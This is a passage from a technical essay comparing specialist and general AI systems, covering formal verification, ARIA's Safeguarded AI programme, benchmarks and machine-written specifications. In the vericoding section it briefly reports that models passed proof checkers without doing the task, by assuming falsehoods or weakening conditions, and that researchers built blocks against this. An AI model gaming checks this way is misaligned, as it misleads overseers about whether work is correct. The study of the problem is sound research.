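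The proponents accept this. seL4's developers likewise acknowledge that a cosmic ray that changes a bit of memory would invalidate the kernel's guarantees. The proponents suggest checking the model continually while the system runs. If the water rises by 0.6 metres in a minute, the model is wrong, and a monitor can raise the alarm. Dalrymple also describes a design in which a verifier approves each action only if a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier can't establish this in time, the backup takes over. These measures help if the danger develops slowly enough for the monitor to detect it and if the backup's own model is right.

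Dickson's second objection is that many dangers involve systems too complicated to model. One proposal he criticises is a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make a dangerous pathogen. Proving this would require predicting what an organism will do in a human body from its DNA sequence, which biologists can't do in general. Even a good model needs accurate data about the starting state, which is often impossible to measure.

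Proponents reply that a safety proof needs only limits, not exact predictions. The tank's model, for example, only sets an upper limit of 0.5 metres a minute on how fast the water can rise. Similarly, Dalrymple wants a guarantee that holds for a whole family of starting conditions, so nobody has to know which one is real. But wider limits force the controller to be more cautious. If engineers could prove only that the water won't rise faster than 3 metres a minute, the controller would have to stop filling at 6.5 metres to keep the same margin. If the limit were 10 metres a minute, it could never open the valve. For a complicated system, limits wide enough to be certain may leave no useful action that anyone can prove safe.

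Dalrymple's thesis, which appeared a few months before Dickson's essay, had already limited the early applications. They should be systems that scientists broadly understand and can measure, where small differences at the start don't greatly change the outcome and the difficulty comes from the number of components. Balancing an electricity grid fits this description well, but designing a machine that refuses to make any pathogen doesn't. Limiting the scope this way is a convincing answer to Dickson for grids and supply chains, but it means accepting much of Dickson's point about biology.

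Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon, and notes that a proof sent with a physical device doesn't show that the device matches its description. Somebody has to inspect the device, perhaps repeatedly. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since he wrote, but better proofs don't replace missing measurements or physical inspections.

### Specifications for social systems

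Specifications for offices, markets and public services are also difficult because people disagree about what the result should be, as MYCIN's judges did. A proof can show that an automated system meets a standard of fairness, but people still have to choose the standard. People also change their behaviour in response to a system, so a model that was accurate before the system was introduced may become inaccurate.

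Some social processes are regular enough to try verifying formally. The University of Oxford (2025) announced a project to give quantitative guarantees for AI in business processes, using probabilistic models and a verification program called PRISM. To illustrate such a guarantee, suppose an automated system returns one insurance claim in ten for another round of checks. If the rounds are independent, one claim in a thousand will still be unfinished after three rounds (0.1³). But a claim that fails once is often difficult and therefore more likely to fail again, so the true figure could be much higher. The guarantee also covers only the delay, not whether the final decision was fair.

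### What changed in Safeguarded AI

ARIA funded Dalrymple's proposal as a programme called Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million. The 2024 thesis divided it into three areas. The first was to build a language for models and specifications and a program for checking proofs. The second was to fine-tune leading AI systems to help write these models, search for proofs and train controllers. The third was to apply the results to physical systems such as electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials. The programme aimed to demonstrate, in at least one narrow domain, an application worth billions of pounds in which an AI system outperformed existing operations and had quantitative safety guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to use advanced AI only with such safeguards.

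ARIA dropped the machine-learning area first. In 2025 it invited bids for a single £18 million grant to run the whole area, with a deadline of 1 October, but by late November it had cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says it was already more likely than not that no team would have won. Leading models had improved faster than he expected over the previous year, and he now thought they would soon gain many of the skills the grant was meant to develop, even without it.

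This decision counts against one kind of specialist in the argument about bounded domains, the model tuned for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA had planned to fund such models, but concluded that general models would acquire most of those skills anyway. It did not conclude that the proof checker or the written specifications were unnecessary, and it moved the £18 million into tools for producing and checking them.

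ARIA then dropped a second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and said it would focus on cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The first-round projects were to run to completion. One first-round team had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and modeled its processes. ARIA had wanted to show a safer way to release powerful AI than a general chat interface, but it explained that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

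Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and he became a technical adviser. Ammann's version 2.0 of the thesis appeared in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

None of these reasons is a failed attempt to model a power grid. But the programme now focuses on a domain where modelling is much easier, and leaves its boldest claim, about guarantees for physical systems, largely for later.

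In its funding call, ARIA explains how formal verification could prevent "pure cyber" attacks, which are made by sending data to a computer over a network or other connection. The attacker looks for an input that makes the code do something its designers didn't intend. If developers can specify everything the code is allowed to do and prove that it does nothing else, no such input exists. One precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme in which software that included seL4 withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter.

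The definition excludes attacks that trick employees into giving away passwords, badly configured systems, tampered software from suppliers, and physical side channels. ARIA puts pure cyber at 30 to 40 percent of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the cost. The call also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that its threat model may omit real attacks. It therefore provides for an independent "red team", which Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest is worth paying for. In each eight-week cycle, the other teams build and verify a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

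The call offered £20 million, and ARIA has since announced eight projects that share £22 million. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. The teams were to start in September 2026 at the earliest, so there has been little time for results.

### One language for many models

The part of the programme most relevant to joining domains, a common language for describing them, has remained through every change. Engineers describe a power grid with differential equations, a queue with probabilities and a computer program with logic. A proof about a system that includes all three needs a language that can express them together. In one of Dalrymple's examples, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity, while work on a vaccine changes the course of the epidemic.

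The programme aims to create a "meta-ontology", a general framework in which people and AI systems can build many models and lists of the kinds of things in the world, rather than to write down the contents of every domain, as Cyc tried to do. Dalrymple's thesis rejects the idea that people could write one fixed list, citing the AI researcher Richard Sutton's argument that the world's complexity is endless. Ammann argues that choosing any one existing modelling language would limit what the programme could cover. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages.

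Much of the theory comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine. Researchers draw a system as boxes connected by wires. Each box is a model, and each wire carries a particular kind of quantity. Several connected boxes make a larger box, which can itself be part of a larger system. A wire that carries megawatts can't connect to an input for a number of patients, so the language catches some mistakes automatically.

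Proofs can combine in a similar way if each states what it assumes and what it guarantees. The proof for the water tank assumes that the open valve raises the level by at most 0.5 metres a minute. Suppose another team models the pumps upstream and proves that they can never raise the level by more than 0.4 metres a minute. The two proofs then combine, so nobody has to analyse the tank and the pumps as one system. If the pumps could raise the level by 0.7 metres a minute, the teams would find the mismatch before connecting the pumps to the tank. Ammann also wants the database that stores these models to accept a change only if it comes with any proof it needs, and to identify the violated condition when two teams' changes conflict.

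This is a better way to join domains than most of the methods available to Cyc's developers or to teams of language models, because it forces people to state some assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. But somebody still has to realise that a lockdown affects the power grid and estimate by how much. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and most business software came to rely on.

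## How do domain-built systems compare with general trained ones?

Dalrymple rejected a fixed list of the world's contents, citing Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually prove the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years, while a hand-written rule does not improve over that time.

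Sutton describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a program and it improves, but later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold the program back. The breakthrough then comes from scaling up search (trying many possibilities) or learning. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs that contained hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers gave up their hand-designed edge and shape detectors.

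These examples all concern where a program's knowledge comes from, not how many tasks it should do. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, could play only chess, and people had given it the rules and the definition of a win. Sutton's lesson is therefore an argument against hand-written knowledge, the approach Cyc took furthest, but not against exact specifications or single-purpose systems. For example, developers added a neural network for judging positions to the chess program Stockfish in 2020 and removed the last of its hand-written evaluation in 2024, but it still plays only chess.

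Deep Blue relied on more human chess knowledge than Sutton's essay suggests. Its designers gave it about 8,000 features for judging a position, adjusted many of them by hand, and had grandmasters prepare its openings. Sutton's claim is also about the long run. In the shorter term, Digital saved money with XCON for years before anyone could have trained a network to do the same job.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

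Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but think that one AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. They argue that spreading a fixed budget over more tasks leaves less for each. This is true if the tasks have nothing in common, but a foundation model has to learn a shared skill only once. Goldfeder's group also points to "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for the same parameters and training on one makes a model worse at another. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure.

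Their mathematical argument uses the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search methods in 1997. Wolpert had already proved similar theorems for learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with a bowl of oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the previous days' results. There are eight possible sequences of breakfasts. Suppose one person always predicts the same as yesterday, another always predicts the opposite, and both guess T on the first day:

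| Wrong predictions | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTT | TNT |
| 1 | TTN, TNN, NNN | TTN, TNN, NTN |
| 2 | TNT, NTT, NNT | TTT, NTT, NNT |
| 3 | NTN | NNN |

Each of the 128 possible prediction rules gets every prediction right for one sequence, one wrong for three sequences, two wrong for another three, and all wrong for the remaining one. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule is therefore wrong half the time on average.

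The result depends on the assumption that all sequences are equally likely. Under that assumption, yesterday's breakfast carries no information about today's, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe it as one that makes learning impossible. If instead the oats come in large sacks, and each day's breakfast has an 80 percent chance of matching the previous day's, "same as yesterday" is right 80 percent of the time after the first day and "opposite of yesterday" only 20 percent.

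Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw the narrower lesson that any method working from data alone must favour some possibilities over others. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues when they reject definitions of general intelligence that cover every computable task. The theorem doesn't support their further conclusion that generality is intractable in practice, because a specialist does no better than a generalist if all problems are equally likely. A specialist gains only when its problems have a structure that suits it, and a generalist can gain in the same way if different fields share enough structure.

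In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that fields do share a great deal of structure. They measure this structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a data set. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin tosses usually need a program about as long as the list of results. Almost all possible data sets are like the coin tosses, for the same reason that almost none of Ginsberg's tables could be compressed. But real data sets compress well, and neural networks tend to favour simple patterns.

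Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on airline delays and advertisement clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. They proved that the networks would do better than guessing on new cases. They did not show that a vision network is the best choice for predicting delays, so a specialized model might still do better.

A broad system could also contain several specialists and choose between them by testing each on examples it has set aside. With k candidates and n examples, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the chosen candidate's true error rate exceeds its measured rate by no more than

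√((ln k + ln 20) / 2n)

With 10,000 examples, this is 2.2 percentage points for a thousand candidates and 2.9 for a million. So a system with enough examples from a field can keep most of the benefit of having the right specialist.

Wolpert has since warned against reading too much into objections like these. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he explains that he never claimed all problems were equally likely. But showing that they aren't doesn't establish which method to use, because the method has to suit the problems that actually occur. If tasty and tasteless breakfasts alternate, predicting "same as yesterday" is worse than guessing. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a preference for structured problems in general can give some methods an advantage without favouring any one field, though no real computer can run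 the ideal versions of these methods. Wolpert would count that preference as an assumption too. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether general training or specialisation works better for real tasks.

### Hand-designed strategies in programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a model that used a hand-designed contest strategy with a later one that did not. OpenAI started with o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering. It gave o1 further training on programming and a strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils, and called the result o1-ioi. The strategy had four steps:

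1. Split each problem into its separately scored subtasks, and write 10,000 programs for each.
2. Run the programs on test inputs that the model has generated, and group those that give identical outputs.
3. Score each group using a learned measure of quality and the results of the tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

OpenAI then tested o3, a later model with much more reinforcement learning, without this strategy. It rated all the systems on simulated contests from the website Codeforces:

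| System | Rating | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The hand-designed steps added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, three times as much as its extra training did. Most of that gain came from the simplest step, rejecting programs that failed the public tests. But o3, which didn't use these steps, was rated 510 points higher than o1-ioi with them.

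At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs chosen at random from those it had written would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal, so its main difficulty was recognising its good programs. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems with the normal limit of 50 submissions, and o3 scored 396. Without anyone designing this step for it, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the outputs with those of its fast one.

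The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the strategy, because o3 also had more training and, for the IOI test, more recent data. OpenAI also kept one simple rule for o3, which was to submit the 50 of 1,024 attempts that had used the most computation. The results show that general training quickly overtook the hand-designed strategy, but they don't show that the strategy was useless. The strategy was harder to reuse, though, because part of it involved rejecting programs that failed public tests, and some tasks have no such tests. HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 larger software projects, has none, but o1 still completed about 64 percent of the projects on its first attempt.

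Similar strategies can still help weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, by grouping and ranking its programs (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines extra training on contest problems with a procedure that repeatedly revises the answers. These systems are specialised, but they learned to program from examples and tests, without anyone writing rules about algorithms.

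### Formal and ordinary proofs at the mathematics olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind entered two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first translated the problems into formal languages. For the algebra and number theory problems, AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a small program check every step. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, but the systems took up to three days on some problems.

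A year later, Google DeepMind used Deep Think, a version of its general Gemini model. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit, and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental reasoning model, whose proofs were graded by three former medallists.

This was a clear advance, but the two results differ in more than whether the system was specialist or general. The contests had different problems, and AI had improved in the meantime. Google had also trained Gemini further on proofs and given it a collection of worked solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. Formal systems improved too. The company Harmonic reported that its system, Aristotle, had proved five of the 2025 problems in Lean, as many as Gemini solved. Experts had to mark Gemini's proofs, while a program could check Aristotle's.

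General models have since gone beyond school contests. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. This result supports ARIA's decision not to fund a specialist model for mathematics.

### Models trained on a medical knowledge graph

Belova's group offers QwQ-Med-3 as its main evidence that organised domain knowledge helps. Its developers took that knowledge from a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies maintained by experts. They built their main test, ICD-Bench, from the same graph, with 3,675 multiple-choice questions divided equally among 15 groups of diseases.

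One question describes a woman with migraines who has taken a contraceptive containing ethinylestradiol for ten years and has small bright spots on a brain scan. The graph lists ethinylestradiol as a risk factor for strokes, and strokes as a possible cause of gliosis, or scarring in the brain. The correct answer is therefore "reactive gliosis".

*Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* reports that the developers removed training questions that followed the same path through the graph as a test question or closely resembled one in wording. They kept questions that shared only part of a path with a test question. QwQ-Med-3 had therefore seen many of the individual facts in the test, and had practised on questions that the same language model had written in the same style as the test questions.

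On ICD-Bench, QwQ-Med-3 did 10 to 20 percent better than other open models, including QwQ-32B, the model it started from. It also beat OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the developers counted only those models' first answers, while QwQ-Med-3 could take a majority vote over up to 16 attempts. The developers emphasise QwQ-Med-3's lead on the hardest questions, but they defined "hard" as the questions QwQ-32B usually got wrong, so QwQ-32B's near-zero score there follows from that definition.

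They also used four established medical tests that do not come from the graph. These are the percentages correct when both models take a majority vote:

| Test | QwQ-32B | QwQ-Med-3 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| PubMedQA | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| MedMCQA | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| MMLU, medical questions | 91.6 | 92.9 |

QwQ-Med-3's average is only about 0.4 points higher, and it scores lower than its base model on MedQA. The developers point out that these tests mostly require recall, whereas they trained the model to connect facts. That may explain the small gain, but ICD-Bench is still almost the only evidence for a large one.

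Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, also used the graph to reward a model's reasoning. They trained Qwen3 14B, a model less than half the size of QwQ-32B, on 19,660 worked exercises, followed by 5,000 more with rewards. Apart from a penalty for repetition, the reward was the sum of two scores:

- The answer earns 0.1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
- The reasoning earns 1.2 times the share of the path's terms that it mentions, plus 0.3 if it mentions at least two of them.

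Suppose the path has four terms and the model mentions three. The reasoning scores 1.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the total is 1.3 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. A right answer that mentions none of the terms scores only 0.1. The scheme can therefore give a wrong answer that uses the expected terms a higher score than a right answer reached another way. It also doesn't check whether the reasoning connects the terms correctly.

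The trained model still did well on ICD-Bench, scoring 83.6 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for the same model trained only on worked exercises. On questions that require five steps through the graph, it scored 89.3 percent and beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, although none of its training questions had more than three steps. With only 225 such questions, the score has a margin of error of about 4 points. The model also scored higher on these questions than on shorter ones, so the number of steps may be a poor measure of difficulty.

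Kansal and Jha found little sign that the model had memorised paths. It scored 82.0 percent on questions that shared no link in the graph with a training question, and 78.4 percent on those that shared three links in a row. But the exercises, the rewards and the test all came from one graph, and they reported no results from an outside test. The model may have learned how this graph describes medicine and how its questions are usually written, as well as how to reason about patients.

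In their experiments with a smaller model, the path reward seemed to have a modest effect. Training on worked exercises alone gave a score of 70.9 percent. Adding rewards based only on whether the answer was right, with a heavy penalty for mistakes, raised the score to 79.5 percent, and adding the path reward raised it to 82.2 percent. About three-quarters of the improvement came without the path reward, though the questions and answers still came from the graph. A fairer comparison with general models would let GPT-5.2 look up facts in the same graph, or train the small model on an equal number of ordinary medical questions.

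### Unfamiliar tasks and the test harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a much better test of whether a model can handle tasks that nobody prepared it for. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper released with the test in March by the foundation that runs it, put the best score by a leading general model at 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, gives Astra's September score as 62.7 percent.

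On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 percent with a different harness (the software that presents the game to the model and passes back its moves). The foundation uses its standard harness to compare models from different companies, while this one used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the record of the game that it can draw on. Changing the harness raised the score by 37 points, so the score depends on both the model and the harness, just as Blockhead's success depended partly on its visual system. But managing context is useful for many kinds of task, so the higher score is not evidence for writing down the rules of each game.

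These results weaken the case that general competence requires people to describe every domain first, but they don't show that a general model can do anything without preparation. Developers had about six months to study the public sample games, so the September scores are weaker evidence of performance on unfamiliar tasks than the March scores were. General models also have more trouble when success is hard to define. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave questions from unpublished research to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both of the resulting papers.

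### Where specialist systems still lead

Specialized systems are still the main tools for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, won the field's blind test, CASP, by a wide margin in 2020. In the 2024 round, the leading groups mostly built on AlphaFold 2 or its successor, AlphaFold 3. No published blind test appears to show a general language model outperforming such systems without using one, though the CASP evidence is now two years old.

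AlphaFold 3 also supports the distinction that Goldfeder and colleagues draw between domain knowledge and specialisation. Its designers simplified the part that compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives and removed a component with built-in geometry. The system handled more kinds of molecule than its predecessor with less biology and geometry in its design, but it was still specialised.

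Weather forecasting has a similar division of labour. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running AIFS, a learned weather model, alongside its physics-based one. The centre reported that AIFS was up to 20 percent better on some measures. However, AIFS learned from decades of weather records that the centre had reconstructed using observations and a physics-based model, and its forecasts start from an estimate of current conditions made in much the same way. AIFS therefore still depended on hand-written physics, even where it gave the better forecast.

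Specialized systems also have an advantage when a small computer must produce an answer quickly. Julian and colleagues' network for aircraft can do this, but a large language model can't, even if it has learned a lot about flying.

A general model can use specialists like these as tools. For example, it can interpret a biologist's question, run AlphaFold and explain the prediction. Developers then need to build a specialist only where it does better or costs less than the general model.

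## Can language models write the specifications?

Project Halo's teams spent about $10,000 to encode each page of a chemistry textbook, and Lenat's team once estimated 80 minutes for each rule in Cyc. A language model can draft a page of rules in under a minute. Language models could make the domain-by-domain approach practical if drafting was the main expense in the earlier projects. But people also spent time working out what the rules should say and checking them, and fast drafting helps less with that.

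### From a request to a checked program

A person who asks for a program, and wants proof that it works, depends on five steps:

| Step | What can go wrong | Can a proof checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the person wants | The person leaves something out | No |
| Write a formal specification | A condition is missing or too weak | No |
| Write the program and a proof | The program has a bug, or the proof has a gap | Yes |
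| Check the proof | The checker itself has a fault | No, but the checker can be small |
| Confirm that the specification says what the person meant | The person approves a formula without understanding it | No |

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person may want [1, 2, 3, 4], while another may want only the numbers that appear once, [1, 3, 4]. A language model will typically write a program for the first reading. Even if a proof checker confirmed that this program meets a specification of the first reading, the second person would still get the wrong list.

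Lahiri expresses the second reading as two conditions. Every number in the output must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the output. Even these conditions allow a wrong answer, such as 4, 3, 1, 1, because neither restricts the order of the output or how often a number appears in it.

Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Comparing it with the user's request may not help, because anything missing from the request is probably missing from the specification too, as *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) explains. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) finds that most tools that turn requirements into formal language check whether the output is well formed, but offer little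 support for checking whether it captures the original intent.

### Writing programs to a formal specification

Researchers have tested the third step on its own by giving models a finished specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) calls this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in plain language and accept the result with little or no review.

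One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits with the units first. The specification defines how to read such a list as a number. It then requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the inputs. For the inputs 1, 1 (three) and 1, 0, 1 (five), the output 0, 0, 0, 1 (eight) is correct. The specification doesn't mention carrying, so the model has to write that procedure and prove that it works for lists of any length.

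The team collected 12,504 specifications from existing benchmarks, programming puzzles and the documentation of mathematical software, and tested nine models on those that passed its quality checks. A model had five attempts at most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The tasks used three languages. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, while in Lean the model has to guide the proof more closely.

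| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The last column is a fair measure of what developers could get by using all nine models, because the checker identifies which attempts worked. But the models could also get past the checker without solving the task, either by assuming something false, from which any conclusion follows, or by replacing a difficult condition with one that is always true. The researchers wrote software to block these tricks.

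They then inspected five successful solutions for each language and task source. In about 9 percent the specification was too weak, and in another 15 percent a model had badly translated someone's original specification. So about a quarter of the inspected programs had a valid proof of something other than what the task's author intended. Adding a plain-language description to the specification did not significantly improve the models' success rate.

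These models are now more than a year old, and progress has been fast. On an earlier test, in which models add the missing proof hints to existing Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent in the vericoding study. Models are further ahead in proving mathematics. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the leading systems prove more than 90 percent of a standard set of olympiad-level statements. Bursuc and colleagues think the Lean scores are low mostly because training concentrated on mathematics rather than programs.

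Most vericoding solutions take fewer than 100 lines. *Vero* (2026) sets a harder task, building whole collections of verified software, and counts only complete solutions. When a condition is unproved, the proof may just be missing, or the program may violate the condition.

### Starting from plain language

Scores fall sharply when models also have to write the specification. *VeriContest* (2026) uses problems from programming contests and tests each step separately as well as the whole sequence:

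| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the specification from a description | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| Write the program from a description | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Do all three for the same problem | 6.8% | 3.6% |

The success rates for the whole sequence are close to what they would be if the steps failed independently, which for GPT-5.5 is about 7.7 percent (0.572 × 0.975 × 0.138). Proof is the step that fails most often, but it is also the one where a model can get exact feedback from a checker on what failed. If GPT-5.5 could prove everything, the same calculation would give about 56 percent, and nearly all the remaining failures would come from the specifications.

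Models do much better when the program already exists and comes with tests. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together on 110 moderately complex Dafny programs. The two models wrote specifications and proof hints that let the verifier accept 98.2 percent of the programs within eight attempts. The tests exposed all the defects in the specifications, though in a few cases the researchers first had to add tests that were supposed to fail. Machine-written specifications are therefore promising in domains with plenty of worked examples, but someone has to supply the examples.

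Results also depend heavily on how researchers grade the specifications. TLA+ is a language for describing systems with many parts that act at once, such as a group of servers. A program called a model checker explores every state the described system can reach. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 freely available models on 26 specifications, with four kinds of prompt. With the best prompts for each measure, 26.6 percent of the outputs had valid syntax and 8.6 percent passed the model checker. No output passed the model checker with the other three kinds of prompt, but the recorded errors included missing modules and conflicts between directories, which are weak evidence of whether a model understood the requirement.

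In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) marked the same set of model outputs in different ways, and the share counted as correct ranged from 1.7 to 18.7 percent. One choice was whether to tell the model which names the checker's settings file would use. A model that isn't told might describe a water tank correctly but fail only because it calls the safety condition "NoOverflow" when the file expects "TankSafe".

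### Testing a specification with examples

People can test a specification before anyone writes the program. Lahiri describes two measures that need only sample inputs and their correct outputs. A specification is sound on those samples if it accepts every correct output. It is complete to the extent that it rejects outputs deliberately made wrong.

For example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to have no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, as with the first attempt at specifying a sort. Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so the right answer is 2, 3:

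| Output | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (right) | accepts | accepts |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |
| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| 2, 3, 4 | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 2 | rejects | rejects |

Both specifications are sound on this sample, but GPT-4's is only 50 percent complete. The corrected one also requires that every element in both lists appear in the result. In the full evaluation, automatic tests of this kind found five faulty entries that human reviewers had missed. But the tests depend on the quality of the examples, and the wrong outputs have to resemble mistakes that programs make.

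Examples also make it easier for people to say what they mean. The TiCoder system writes several programs for a request, looks for an input that gives different outputs, and asks the user whether one of those outputs is right. If the request is to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who says no rules out every program that keeps repeats, without reading any logic. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about machine-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent. Digital's experts could similarly state a rule once XCON had broken it, but TiCoder asks before the mistake does any harm. However, if all the programs reflect the same misunderstanding of the request, their outputs won't differ and the user won't be asked about it.

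Some fields already have detailed written standards. The 3DGen system used language models to translate the published descriptions of 20 internet data formats into a specialised language, from which other software generates programs that are proved correct. This shows that models can formalise an existing standard. It doesn't show that they can create one, because internet engineers had already spent years agreeing on those descriptions.

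Many tasks for AI agents have no such standard, and developers settle for a script that inspects the result. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested how well models write these scripts on 222 tasks. On its 100-point accuracy scale, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.1 with a common harness and 58.0 with OpenAI's own, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 with the common harness and 66.2 with Anthropic's. So even recent models write checkers that make many mistakes, and passing such a check gives far less assurance than a proof that the program is correct.

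### Skill files for agents

Since late 2025, people have also written domain knowledge in ordinary language for general models to read. A "skill" is a folder containing a file of instructions for one type of task, and sometimes scripts or reference material. An agent reads it when a task seems to need it. As in the old expert systems, people write the knowledge by hand, but a trained model interprets it, so they don't have to define every term.

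*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these files help on 87 tasks from eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours. Each of 18 combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times with skill files that people had selected and three times without. The files were not allowed to contain a solution to the task being attempted. Ordinary test scripts marked the results.

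On average, the skill files raised the pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics, where models already know more of the usual procedures. Shorter files worked better, and the most exhaustive ones added only 0.7 points, though only five tasks had them. On 13 tasks the files made results worse, often because they prescribed an elaborate procedure where a simple one would have worked.

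The researchers also had three agents write their own skill files. In one session, an agent read the task and, without solving it, wrote instructions for that type of work. An agent in a fresh session then attempted the task with only those instructions.

| Model and harness | No skill file | Model-written file | Curated file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
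| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

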